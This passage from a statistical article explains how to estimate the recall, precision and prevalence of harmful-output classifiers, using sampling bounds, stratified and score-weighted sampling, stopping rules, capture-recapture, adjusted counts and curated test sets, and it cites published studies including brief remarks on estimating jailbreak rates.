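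When reviewers have labelled only a sample of the flagged items, they also need a lower bound on the number of positives among all the flagged items. Either bound can be wrong, so Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the 5% chance of error between the two bounds. Suppose the company labels 1,000 of the 10,000 flagged outputs and finds 600 harmful, and finds none in a sample of 3,000 rejected outputs. With a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the flagged pile contains at least about 5,690 harmful outputs and the rejected pile at most about 1,220. Recall is then at least 0.82, only four points lower than the bound with all 10,000 flagged outputs labelled.

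The binomial formula assumes that reviewers could draw the same item twice. When they sample without repeats, the hypergeometric distribution gives a slightly tighter bound. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, where reviewers found no positives among 300 sentences sampled from 70,000 rejected ones, it lowers the upper bound on the number of misses from 856 to 853.

### Confidence intervals for recall

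Many readers want a range around the estimate as well as a lower bound. The usual formula for this range assumes that estimates follow a normal distribution, with a spread calculated from the sample. If reviewers have read all the flagged items and find no positives in the sample of rejected items, the calculated spread is zero and the formula gives a recall of 100% with no margin of error. Webber found that in many cases the formula's intervals contain the true recall less often than they should, especially when few rejected items are positive.

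Webber tested nine kinds of interval on simulated collections, including some modelled on the TREC legal tasks of 2008 and 2009. In those tasks, teams searched large document collections for evidence in mock lawsuits. In the simulations based on these tasks, the sample typically covered only 0.5% of the rejected documents, and recall ranged from almost nothing to 84%.

The method Webber recommends starts by adding half a positive and half a negative to each sample's counts. It then uses a beta-binomial distribution for each pile to describe how many positives the pile might contain. It draws 40,000 pairs of totals from these distributions, calculates recall for each pair and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. On average, these intervals contained the true recall about 95% of the time.

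When a sample of 3,000 rejected outputs contains three positives, this method gives a recall interval of about 0.69 to 0.96, while the normal formula gives 0.72 to 1.00. The normal interval is symmetric around 0.86, although three positives in the sample are much more compatible with a recall of 0.70 than with 1.00.

An interval that contains the true value 95% of the time on average may do so less often for a particular collection. Exact bounds avoid this by being wider than necessary in most cases. For a single rate and a sample of 20, Webber calculates that exact 95% intervals contain the true value 97.7% of the time on average, compared with 85.1% for intervals based on the normal approximation. An evaluator who has to guarantee a minimum recall should use the exact bound. Webber's interval is better for describing how uncertain an estimate is.

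### Dividing the labels between the two piles

A simple random sample of the whole collection wastes few labels on flagged items when the classifier flags only 1% of them, but it also says little about precision. Of 4,000 outputs drawn from the running example, only about 40 would be flagged ones. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of labels so that the estimate of recall is as accurate as possible:

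flagged labels / rejected labels = √(odds among rejected items / odds among flagged items)

The odds are the number of positives divided by the number of negatives. If R is 12,000, the odds are 1.5 among flagged outputs and about 0.006 among rejected ones, so the company should label about one flagged output for every 16 rejected ones. The table applies their formulas to a budget of 4,000 labels, assuming nobody has labelled any outputs yet.

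| Flagged labels | Rejected labels | 95% margin for precision | 95% margin for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,960 | ±15 points | ±12 points |
| 240 | 3,760 | ±6 points | ±11 points |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | ±2 points | ±14 points |

Moving 200 labels from the rejected pile to the flagged pile makes the precision estimate far more accurate and the recall estimate slightly more accurate. An equal split improves the precision estimate further but makes the recall estimate less accurate. Even with the best split, reducing the margin of error for recall to five points would take about 17,800 labels.

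Shang and colleagues used the method to plan regular checks of three classifiers that sort incoming messages at Yahoo Mail. They wanted a margin of error of at most five percentage points for both precision and recall.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Flagged emails per 100 rejected | Flagged labels | Rejected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 67% | 4.6 | 307 | 4,410 |
| 2 | 86% | 56% | 3.3 | 265 | 4,340 |
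| 3 | 90% | 66% | 45.8 | 141 | 306 |

The third classifier needs about a tenth as many labels because the type of email it detects is common. More than a fifth of the emails it rejects are positives, so a sample of 306 contains about 65 positives. For the other two, only about 2% of the rejected emails are positives.

The best split of labels between flagged and rejected items depends on recall, which the evaluator doesn't know yet. Shang and colleagues use a value from tests run before the classifier's launch. A rough guess is enough to plan the sample, because they show that the margin of error for recall grows slowly when reviewers label more flagged items than the formula suggests.

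In simulations by Shang and colleagues, intervals based on a normal approximation contained the true recall 94% to 96% of the time. They tested only samples in which reviewers could expect to find about ten or more missed positives, and they applied the approximation to the logarithm of a ratio, which allows for lopsided intervals. These choices may explain why their results seem to conflict with Webber's. Their formula fails if the sample contains no missed positives, which is when evaluators are most tempted to claim perfect recall.

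### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful. Among the 4,000 harmless outputs in the flagged pile, this adds about four false confirmations, which hardly matters. In a sample of 3,000 rejected outputs, it adds about three false misses. Scaling these up to the whole pile would give an estimate of 990 misses and a recall of 86%, even if the classifier had missed nothing.

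A second reviewer can check for this by rereading only the outputs that the first one marked as harmful, which means three extra readings for a sample with three supposed misses. But this doesn't recover harmful outputs that the first reviewer overlooked. When reviewers are known to recognise at least a certain share of positives, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari account for overlooked ones by dividing the upper bound on misses by that share. If the company's reviewers catch at least 80% of harmful outputs and find none in a sample of 3,000, the upper bound on misses rises from 988 to 1,235, and the lower bound on recall falls from 0.86 to 0.83.

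The share that reviewers recognise is hard to measure when only one person assigns the final labels. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used language models to sort 6,639 reported AI security and harm incidents into risk categories, then corrected the counts for the models' errors. One reviewer assigned the final labels for all 1,200 incidents in the answer key. That reviewer's independent judgment differed from the models' majority answer 75% of the time. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often a second reviewer would have disagreed with the first.

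They also had no direct measurements of recall on the harm incidents for 16 of their 20 categories, so they assumed it was roughly 1%. At that recall, each incident found would represent about 100 real ones, so the corrected counts for these categories depend heavily on the assumption.

### Sampling where misses are more likely

Most misses may have scores just below the threshold. In that case, reviewers can get a more accurate estimate by dividing the rejected pile into groups by score, called strata, and labelling a larger share of the high-scoring ones. They estimate the misses in each group separately and add them up:

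estimated misses = sum over groups of (items in group × positives in sample / labels in sample)

Suppose the classifier has missed 6,000 harmful outputs. Of these, 5,000 are among the 90,000 rejected outputs with the highest scores, and 1,000 are among the other 900,000. Labelling a simple random sample of 3,000 rejected outputs gives an estimate of the number missed with a 95% margin of error of about ±2,750. Labelling 1,500 randomly chosen outputs from each group instead reduces the margin to about ±1,840. A simple random sample would need about 6,700 labels to achieve the same margin.

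This advantage disappears if the misses have low scores, for instance because they are in a language the classifier can't handle. If all 6,000 misses were in the low-scoring group, the margin for the stratified sample would be about ±3,710, wider than for the simple sample, because each miss found there would represent 600 outputs instead of 330.

A more lopsided sample can give a badly wrong estimate. If reviewers labelled 2,900 high-scoring outputs and only 100 low-scoring ones, just over half of such samples would contain no misses, and the company would estimate a recall of 100% when the truth was 50%. If they labelled no low-scoring outputs, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's impossibility proof would apply to that group, and the labels would not rule out that all 900,000 were harmful.

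Stratified sampling can also weaken a guarantee while improving an estimate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate an upper bound for each group, split the 5% chance of error between the groups, and add the bounds. If both samples of 1,500 are clean, there could still be about 2,430 misses, so recall is at least 0.71. With a simple random sample of 3,000 clean labels, the lower bound is 0.86. Part of the difference comes from adding two cautious bounds, but even if the group of 900,000 outputs were given the whole 5%, it could still contain about 1,800 misses after 1,500 clean labels.

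Score-weighted sampling, a form of importance sampling, takes the idea further by giving every rejected item its own chance of selection. Reviewers then count each positive they find as 1 divided by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum over positives found of (1 / chance of selection)

A harmful output with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as 10 misses, and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000. The estimated number of misses is correct on average over many samples, but if some misses have very low scores, most samples contain none of them and the estimate is too low. Occasionally a sample contains one, and the estimate is far too high. This problem may not be visible from a single sample, because the spread among the high-scoring positives can look small.

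Evaluators can limit how much any single miss adds to the estimate by using some of their labels on a simple random sample of the rejected outputs. If the company uses 1,500 of its 3,000 labels this way, every rejected output has at least about a 1 in 660 chance of selection, so no single miss can add more than about 660.

They can also form groups using information other than the score. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest grouping by document category or time period, and Webber notes that when several systems search the same collection, the overlaps between their results form natural groups. One useful group here is the outputs that the company's newer classifier flagged and the old one rejected. Reviewers have already labelled every output in this group, including 2,200 harmful ones, so it adds no sampling error to the estimate of the old classifier's misses.

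### Deciding when to stop a review

Lawyers searching for evidence and researchers collecting studies for a systematic review often work with a classifier that suggests documents for them to label and uses the labels to choose the next ones. As relevant documents become rarer, the reviewers have to decide when to stop. The attorneys in Blair and Maron's experiment relied on their own judgment and stopped at an average recall of 20%.

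Legal teams often run an elusion test, in which they review a random sample of the documents they don't otherwise plan to read. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that lawyers may care mainly about how much relevant material remains in those documents, while systematic reviewers usually set a target for recall. An elusion test can estimate the remaining relevant material directly. To estimate recall, the team also needs to know how many relevant documents it has found.

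For systematic reviews, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a stopping rule that applies the hypergeometric distribution to a recall target. The rule is easiest to explain with a random sample of the unread items. Suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that it has found at least 80% of harmful outputs. If it has found 6,000, recall is below 80% when at least 1,501 remain among the rejected outputs. In that case, a random sample of about 1,970 rejected outputs would have at most a 5% chance of containing no harmful ones, so the company can stop if it finds none in the sample. If it plans in advance to allow one miss in the sample, it needs to label about 3,130 outputs.

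The company can't start with the smaller sample and switch to the larger one after finding a miss without raising its chance of stopping too early above 5%. With exactly 1,501 misses, the sample of 1,970 has a 5% chance of passing. There is a further 2.6% chance that it contains one miss and the next 1,160 items contain none, which would pass the test for 3,130. Together, these give a 7.6% chance of stopping too early, and each additional check increases it. To keep the chance at 5%, the company can divide the 5% among a fixed number of checks before it starts, or use a method that stays valid however often it checks.

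Labels can also become less useful for evaluating a classifier once a team has used them to improve it. If the sample reveals missed positives in Spanish and the company retrains the classifier to catch them, the same sample will make the new version look better than it is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require evaluators to finalize the classifier and the audit rules before they see the audit's labels. A team that changes the classifier afterwards needs a fresh sample, though it can use the old labels for training.

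A team can still compare several thresholds if it chooses them in advance. In one of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's examples, a team considers flagging 15%, 30% or 38% of a collection and wants missed items to make up at most 1% of it. Reviewers find no positives in a separate sample of 300 rejected items for each option. If each test gets a third of the 5% chance of error, the upper bounds on missed items are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the collection. The 15% option exceeds the 1% limit, so the team has to flag and read 30% of the items.

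Testing the options in a fixed order can reduce this work. The team starts with the option that flags the most items, moves to stricter ones and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. A stricter threshold never misses fewer positives, so the team can choose an unacceptable option only if the first unacceptable one in the sequence passes by chance. With the same clean samples, the upper bound for the strictest option falls from 1.16% to 0.84%. It now passes, so the team has to read only 15% of the collection.

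## Estimating the total from overlap, error rates or known positives

The company in the running example has confirmed 6,000 harmful outputs among those its classifier flagged. If it knew the classifier's recall, it could calculate the total number of harmful outputs, R, by division:

R = confirmed positives / recall

R would be 7,500 at 80% recall and 12,000 at 50% recall. Labelling a random sample of the rejected outputs estimates recall regardless of where the misses are, but it can take thousands of labels. Three other methods need fewer labels, but they take a recall figure from another source and assume that it applies here.

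| Method | Source of the recall figure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | The share of a second detector's positives that the classifier also found | The two detectors miss positives independently |
| Adjusted counting | The classifier's error rates on an earlier labelled set | The error rates are the same on new items |
| Positive and unlabelled data | The share of already known positives that the classifier flags | The known positives are a random draw from all positives |

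### Overlap between two detectors

Suppose the company also runs a keyword filter, and reviewers confirm 5,000 harmful outputs among those it flags. The classifier had already found 4,000 of these, or 80%. If the filter's finds are typical of all harmful outputs, the classifier's recall is also 80%:

estimated R = found by classifier × found by filter / found by both = 6,000 × 5,000 / 4,000 = 7,500

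Together the detectors found 7,000 different harmful outputs, so about 500 escaped both.

Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a later catch is marked. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 estimate of fish numbers and apply it to literature searches. In one medical review, two researchers searched the same 8,000 or so papers. The first found 177 relevant papers, the second found 265, and 171 were on both lists. Together they found 271 and probably missed about four, so the first researcher alone found only about 64% of the estimated total.

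The company has to record which outputs each detector found, because the two totals alone don't show the overlap. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimators for inspectors who didn't record their joint detections, but says capture-recapture should be more precise when those records exist. Reviewers also have to confirm the positives, since false alarms that only one detector raises would inflate the estimate.

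Webster and Kemp derive formulas for the number of items that two searchers both missed and for its uncertainty. If one searcher alone found a items, the other alone found b, and both found m, then

expected misses = (a + 1)(b + 1) / m

standard deviation = √[(a + 1)(b + 1)(a + m + 1)(b + m + 1) / (m²(m − 1))]

For the company, a is 2,000, b is 1,000 and m is 4,000, which gives 501 misses with a standard deviation of 31. The classifier's recall would then be between 79% and 81%.

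Small overlaps give much less certain results, and with no overlap the estimate is infinite. Webster and Kemp recalculate an example from epidemiology with lists of 323 and 101 men that have only three in common. Their formulas give a total of about 11,000 with a standard deviation of about 7,600. These formulas apply when both searchers look for everything. If each had instead stopped at a quota set in advance, the first formula would divide by m − 2 and the total would be about 32,200.

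### When both detectors favour easy cases

The formulas assume that every positive is equally easy to find. Suppose R is 15,000 and half of the harmful outputs use coded language that neither detector recognises. Of the 7,500 explicit outputs, the classifier finds 80% and the filter finds two thirds, independently of each other. They would find 6,000 and 5,000, with 4,000 in common, as before. The estimate would still be 7,500, which covers only the explicit outputs, and the classifier's recall would be 40% instead of 80%. The margin of one percentage point doesn't account for this error, because it reflects only chance variation in the overlap.

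The same problem arises, less severely, when both detectors find some of the difficult cases:

| Group | Harmful outputs | Classifier finds | Filter finds | Both find | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 5,000 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 150 | 10,000 |
| All | 15,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 3,750 | 8,000 |

Within each group, the detectors are independent and the formula is correct. When applied to the combined figures, the formula gives a total that is 7,000 too low, because an output that one detector finds is probably an easy one, which the other is more likely to find too. If the company can tell the groups apart, for example by language, it can avoid this error by calculating each group's total separately and adding them. The sum will still leave out any group that both detectors miss completely.

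Detectors with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one works mainly on English and the other mainly on Spanish, they will find few of the same positives, and the estimate will be too high.

Using detectors that work in different ways can reduce the dependence. Bommannavar, Kolcz and Rajaraman (2014), in *Recall estimation for rare topic retrieval from large corpuses*, estimated the recall of social-media classifiers using pairs of classifiers that were "sufficiently independent". They tested keyword filters and more complex classifiers. Under what they call reasonable conditions, the estimates were within 0.10 of the true recall, with a relative error of at most 15%. The method cost up to 1,000 times less than unbiased sampling.

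A saving of that size is plausible. At the rate of missed violations that Wei and colleagues consider typical, reviewers must label about 1,000 random items to find one. If half of the items a filter flags are positives, reviewers need to label only about two flagged items to find a positive. The company could label 800 of the filter's flagged outputs, find about 400 harmful ones and estimate the classifier's recall to within about four percentage points. But this calculation, like the reported accuracy, applies only to detectors that miss positives independently. Two classifiers trained on the same examples would probably not meet that condition.

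Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, doubt that the condition holds for content moderation. They consider using audits and appeals to count the posts that a platform removed wrongly. Auditors are more likely to notice an obvious mistake, and users are more likely to appeal it, so the two signals are positively dependent. The chance of detection also varies sharply between posts. They conclude that the estimate is "unstable to the point of uselessness". Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure the dependence. The same reasoning applies to harmful outputs, since the most blatant ones are the easiest for both classifiers and users to notice.

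Agarwal and colleagues propose using confirmed reports to set an upper limit on recall:

recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ) × C)

Recall is at most T / (T + (1 − δ)C), where T is the number of correct removals, C is the number of items the platform left up and later removed after a report, and δ is the largest share of those later removals that might not be genuine misses. The company has 6,000 correct flags and 1,500 user-reported misses, so its classifier's recall is at most 80%, or 82% if up to a tenth of the reports were not genuine. This limit holds even if users report only a few of the misses. Just over 300 genuine misses would rule out a recall of 95%.

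T has to include correct removals by every route, such as account bans, or the upper limit on recall will be too low. For the same reason, a platform that knows T only from a sample needs to use an upper bound on T. Suppose a platform made 100 removals, all correct, and missed five items. Its true recall is 100/105, or 95.2%. If a sample put precision at 95%, the platform would estimate T as 95, and the formula would give a limit of 95/100, or 95%, which is below the true recall.

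### Agreement between systems without any labels

*Precision and Recall Without Ground Truth* (Lamiroy and Sun, 2011) estimates recall using only the systems' decisions. The method gives each item a probability of being positive equal to the share of systems that select it. To avoid probabilities of 0 and 1, it also counts an imaginary system that selects everything and another that selects nothing. With three real systems, an item that all of them select has a probability of 4/5, and one that none of them selects has a probability of 1/5. A system's estimated recall is the sum of the probabilities of the items it selects divided by the sum over all items.

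Lamiroy and Sun tested this on five methods for recognising symbols in wiring diagrams. The calculated ranking mostly agreed with the ranking from human labels, but the method that was clearly best in the human ranking tied with two others in the calculated one. Scoring by agreement tends to penalise a system that finds positives the others miss, because those items have low probabilities.

The method is also unsuitable when positives are rare. With two detectors, each output that neither flags would have a 1/4 probability of being positive. In a collection of a million outputs, the unflagged ones alone would add almost 250,000 to the estimated number of positives.

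### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

The flag rate is the share of all items that a classifier flags. It consists of correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives the adjusted count:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose nobody has reviewed the company's 10,000 flagged outputs yet. They come from 1 million outputs, so the flag rate is 1%. In an earlier labelled test, the classifier had a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Prevalence is then (0.01 − 0.004) / (0.8 − 0.004) = 0.754%, so R, the total number of positives, is about 7,540.

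When positives are rare, this result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Estimated R |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10,030 |
| 0.4% | 7,540 |
| 0.6% | 5,040 |

The last figure is impossible, since reviewers later confirm 6,000 harmful outputs. An error of 0.2 percentage points in the false-positive rate amounts to nearly 2,000 false alarms in a million outputs. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.4% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 15,300 harmless outputs, and even then R could be anywhere from 6,290 to 8,780.

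Reviewing the flagged outputs replaces the assumed number of false alarms with an actual count. The formula then reduces to the one at the start of this section, 6,000 divided by recall, so using it to estimate recall is circular. If the company assumes a recall of 0.8, it gets an R of 7,500, and dividing 6,000 by 7,500 gives 0.8 again. The method can estimate prevalence in new traffic when the company already has a trustworthy recall figure, but it can't test that figure.

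Even with accurate error rates, the company has to decide which ones will stay the same from one dataset to the next. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes prevalence estimation in two steps. An evaluator first compares the classifier's outputs with true labels on a base dataset, then extrapolates to a target dataset. Each extrapolation technique is unbiased only if its own stability assumption holds between the two datasets.

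Suppose R is 12,000 this month, and next month the classifier flags only 7,000 of a million outputs. If harmful outputs became rarer but look the same as before, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and the adjusted count correctly gives about 5,950 harmful outputs. If the topics changed but flagged and rejected outputs are each as likely to be harmful as before, precision and the missed-positive rate stay the same, so there are 4,200 harmful outputs among those flagged and about 6,020 among those rejected, or 10,220 in total. The flag rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

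### Estimating prevalence from scores

In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026) compare these methods on 4.9 million crash records from four US states. They credit Forman with proving in 2008 that counting the records a classifier flags gives a biased total whenever prevalence differs from that in the training data. Forman's adjusted count can be accurate even when the classifier gets many individual records wrong, but it becomes unstable as recall approaches the false-positive rate, because it divides by the difference between them.

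An alternative that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002 uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. It is an expectation-maximisation method, which alternates between revising the probabilities and revising the prevalence. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives an item, s the prevalence in its training data and q the current estimate for the new data. The revised probability is

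revised p = (q/s) × p / [(q/s) × p + ((1 − q)/(1 − s)) × (1 − p)]

The mean of the revised probabilities becomes the next prevalence estimate, q, and the process repeats until q stops changing. For example, if the classifier was trained at 10% prevalence and the current estimate is 1%, a probability of 0.5 is revised to 0.08. The method needs calibrated probabilities, meaning about 30% of the items given a probability of 0.3 should be positives.

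Bello and colleagues first tested the methods in the states they had trained on, using samples with a true prevalence of 2% to 20%. The average error was 0.06 percentage points for expectation-maximisation, 0.08 for the adjusted count and 1.27 for simple counting. In a million outputs, an error of 0.06 points would be 600 outputs, which is 5% of R if R is 12,000 but 60% if R is 1,000.

The methods were much less reliable when Bello and colleagues trained a classifier on three states and applied it to the fourth. The estimated prevalence for Colorado was 3.6%, close to the recorded 3.8%. But the estimates for Iowa were between 1% and 3%, when the recorded figure was 14%, and those for Illinois were effectively zero, when it was 5.3%. Iowa and Illinois also used a broader definition of an animal crash, which may explain part of the difference. The classifier still ranked crashes almost perfectly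 in every state, but its scores for Illinois were far too low. Good ranking in a new setting therefore doesn't guarantee a good count, and neither does agreement between the estimators, which were all far too low for Iowa and Illinois.

Bello and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect missing labels. They relabelled half of Colorado's known wildlife crashes as ordinary ones, and the method estimated the missing labels at 1.89% of all crashes, close to the true figure of 1.91%. They acknowledge that the method would do worse if an agency had omitted a distinct kind of crash. A harm classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of output, so this favourable test is weak evidence of how well the method would count them.

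### SCARCE and very rare failures

For very rare failures, collecting enough examples to estimate a flag rate takes many trials. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about ten million random trials. Their method builds on subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the chance that a structure will fail. Subset simulation divides the rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of all cases reach the first warning level, and a tenth of the cases at each level reach the next, the probability of reaching the fifth level is 1 in 100,000. Estimating it this way takes about 100,000 trials.

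Traditional subset simulation needs an expert to define a measure of how close each case is to failure. SCARCE derives this measure from labelled examples, using a model's internal representation to calculate how close a case is to known failures. At each step it keeps roughly the closest tenth of cases and generates more like them. Wang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, using a million random alterations per image to measure the true failure rate. The true rate averaged 0.40%, SCARCE's estimates were about the same, and the traditional method's averaged 0.96%.

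For language models, Wang and colleagues estimated the probability of a jailbreak, in which a prompt gets a model to break its safety rules. They couldn't define the boundary of this event directly, so SCARCE estimates how often a response scores above a substitute threshold and then corrects the result:

P(jailbreak) = P(above threshold) × precision / recall

This is the same correction as in the running example, where 10,000 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 7,500. The threshold's precision and recall come from labelled data. The efficient sampling therefore makes it easier to estimate how often responses exceed the threshold, but someone still has to find out how many jailbreaks fall below it.

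The experiment used attacks in which one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts to fool another. SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average, but those references were uncertain by about 28% in either direction. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a different style of attack. The error was about 42% with the original precision and recall, but fell to 2.93% after they measured both again on the new attacks. A company facing an unfamiliar attack would need new labels before it could trust the result, and it might not yet have any examples to label.

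SCARCE also has a mathematical guarantee that, under its assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is 20 or more times too high. It has no guarantee against underestimates, which would usually be the more serious error in a safety evaluation.

### Known positives and unlabelled data

In *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data*, Claesen and colleagues show how to calculate bounds on ROC and precision-recall curves when an evaluator has a list of known positives but no confirmed negatives. They assume that the known positives are a random draw from all positives. The share of known positives above any cut-off then estimates recall at that cut-off, even when R is unknown.

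Suppose the company has 400 such outputs and the classifier flags 200 of them. Recall is about 50%, with a 95% interval of 45% to 55%. If nobody has reviewed the 10,000 flagged outputs, precision still depends on R:

precision = recall × R / flagged items

The company can calculate bounds by assuming a range for R, such as 9,600 to 14,400. At the low end of the ranges for R and recall, the classifier has flagged 0.45 × 9,600 = 4,320 harmful outputs, so precision is 43% and the false-positive rate is 0.57%. At the high end, it has flagged 7,920, so precision is 79% and the false-positive rate is 0.21%. Repeating this at every cut-off gives a lower and an upper curve. A larger R raises precision and leaves recall unchanged. In the earlier examples, reviewers had measured precision, so a larger R lowered recall instead.

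The range for R has to come from outside the data or from a separate estimate. For diabetes, Claesen and colleagues suggest using published incidence rates. In the running example, the company can calculate a range from its recall estimate and the 6,000 flagged outputs that its reviewers confirmed as harmful. Dividing 6,000 by the estimated recall of 50% gives an R of 12,000, and the interval for recall gives a range of about 10,900 to 13,300.

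Assuming too low an R can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong classifier. Claesen and colleagues give an example with 5,000 known positives and 45,000 unlabelled items. They compare two models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative. The second model scores higher (73.2% to 72.5%) if all the unlabelled items count as negatives, but the first scores higher (75.5% to 74.7%) if a tenth of them are positives. This reversal can happen only if the models' ROC curves cross.

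Claesen and colleagues tested their bounds on a fully labelled set of 20,000 positives and 20,000 negatives. They hid all the labels except those of 1,000 randomly chosen positives, and the bounds closely matched the true curves. The precision-recall bounds were wider than the ROC bounds and more sensitive to errors in the assumed number of positives. They chose the known positives at random, so the experiment confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether known positives are a random sample in practice.

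Known positives are often easier to detect than the rest. If the company's 400 known harmful outputs came from user reports, they would probably be more blatant than average. The classifier might flag 320 of them, giving an estimated recall of 80% and an estimated R of 7,500, when R is really 12,000. If the 400 outputs came from the classifier's own confirmed flags, its recall would appear to be 100%. Diagnosed diabetics may also have more obvious symptoms than undiagnosed ones, so a model could recognise them more easily.

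The company could get a random sample of harmful outputs by labelling random outputs from the whole collection. But if 1.2% of outputs are harmful, finding 400 would take about 33,000 labels. That is almost twice the 17,800 needed to estimate recall to within five percentage points by dividing labels between flagged and rejected outputs. Known positives save work only if the company already has them for another reason, such as an earlier random audit.

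A small random sample of rejected outputs can still reveal a badly wrong assumption. A sample of 3,000 should contain four or five harmful outputs if R is 7,500, as estimated from the overlap with the keyword filter, but about 27 if R is 15,000.

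## Harmful-output classifiers on curated test sets

Most published evaluations of harm classifiers use a labelled test set, so the evaluators know the total number of positives, R, exactly. They run the classifier on the set and report recall, the false-positive rate and often F1.

### Exact denominators and the authors' idea of harm

The test set in *SITO* has 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless messages, all written by language models, on subjects such as romance scams, bullying and the recruitment of money mules. The commercial classifier flagged 88.6% of the harmful English messages and 1.3% of the harmless English ones. The 95% interval for recall is narrow, at 86.1% to 90.7%, even though the English part has only 1,410 messages. In the running example, it took about 17,800 labels to get a margin of five points in either direction.

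A fixed set also makes comparisons repeatable. *SITO* includes runs on two releases of the classifier, which sent identical requests for 443 of the messages. Recall on these rose from 90.0% to 97.3%, because 18 harmful messages gained a flag and two lost one. Between two runs of the same release, two gained a flag and four lost one, so the improvement was probably real.

However, recall now means the share of the authors' harmful cases that the classifier flags, and other authors might define harm differently. *SITO* counts a message as harmful if it comes from a perpetrator, from a victim of ongoing harm or from someone reporting a specific ongoing incident. Recall in all languages varied with the speaker:

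| Speaker | Harmful messages | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | 814 | 774 | 95.1% |
| Victim | 258 | 232 | 89.9% |
| Third party | 107 | 68 | 63.6% |
| All | 1,179 | 1,074 | 91.1% |

If only perpetrators' messages had counted as harmful, the same classifier decisions would have given a recall of 95.1%. The 300 flags on messages from victims and third parties would have become false positives, raising the false-positive rate from 1.6% to 21%.

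### Why precision does not carry over

Evaluators often make about half of a test set harmful, which gives them enough cases to measure both error rates. But precision on such a set says little about precision in real traffic. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% everywhere:

| Prevalence | Correct flags per million outputs | False flags per million outputs | Precision | F1 |
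|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 15.1% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The precision formula from earlier is easier to use here as a ratio:

correct flags / false flags = (harmful outputs / harmless outputs) × (recall / false-positive rate)

This classifier's recall is 90 times its false-positive rate, so on a test set where half the outputs are harmful, it makes 90 correct flags for every false one. When 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, it makes about 111 false flags for every correct one.

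For half of the flags to be correct at that prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low takes about 33,000 harmless test cases with no false flags. *SITO* has at most 118 English harmless messages in each of its six categories. In three categories the classifier flagged none of them, so its precision on the test set was 100%. But the data are compatible with a false-positive rate of 3.2%, at which only about one flag in five would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. Even much lower rates can be a problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an earlier jailbreak defence that was hard to deploy partly because it refused 0.38% of production traffic.

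The false-positive rate depends on which harmless items the test set includes. *SITO* uses deliberately difficult ones. The classifier flagged 5.8% of the harmful messages that the author made harmless with small edits, 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topics, and none of the other 358 harmless messages. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, so the false-positive rate would be lower there. A dating app or a payment service might have more such messages than most platforms do.

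### When recall carries over

Recall doesn't depend directly on prevalence, but it does depend on what kinds of harm occur:

recall in traffic = sum over types of harm of (share of harmful traffic × recall on that type)

The detection rate on a curated test set also holds for real cases if the test cases of each type are as easy to detect as the real ones, and if either the mix of types is the same or the classifier detects every type equally well.

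An evaluator who knows the real mix of speakers can correct for a different mix in the test set. Suppose half of the harmful messages on a school platform come from perpetrators and half from third parties. With *SITO*'s recall figures for each, the classifier would catch (95.1% + 63.6%) / 2, or about 79%, instead of 91%. If the platform doesn't know its mix, it can say only that recall is between 64% and 95%, and even this assumes that the three kinds of speaker cover all the harm. Measuring the mix properly requires a random sample of harmful messages, which the test set was meant to make unnecessary.

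Reweighting also can't correct for test cases that are easier than real ones, but a small random sample of rejected outputs can reveal a large difference in difficulty.

### How the source of the cases changes recall

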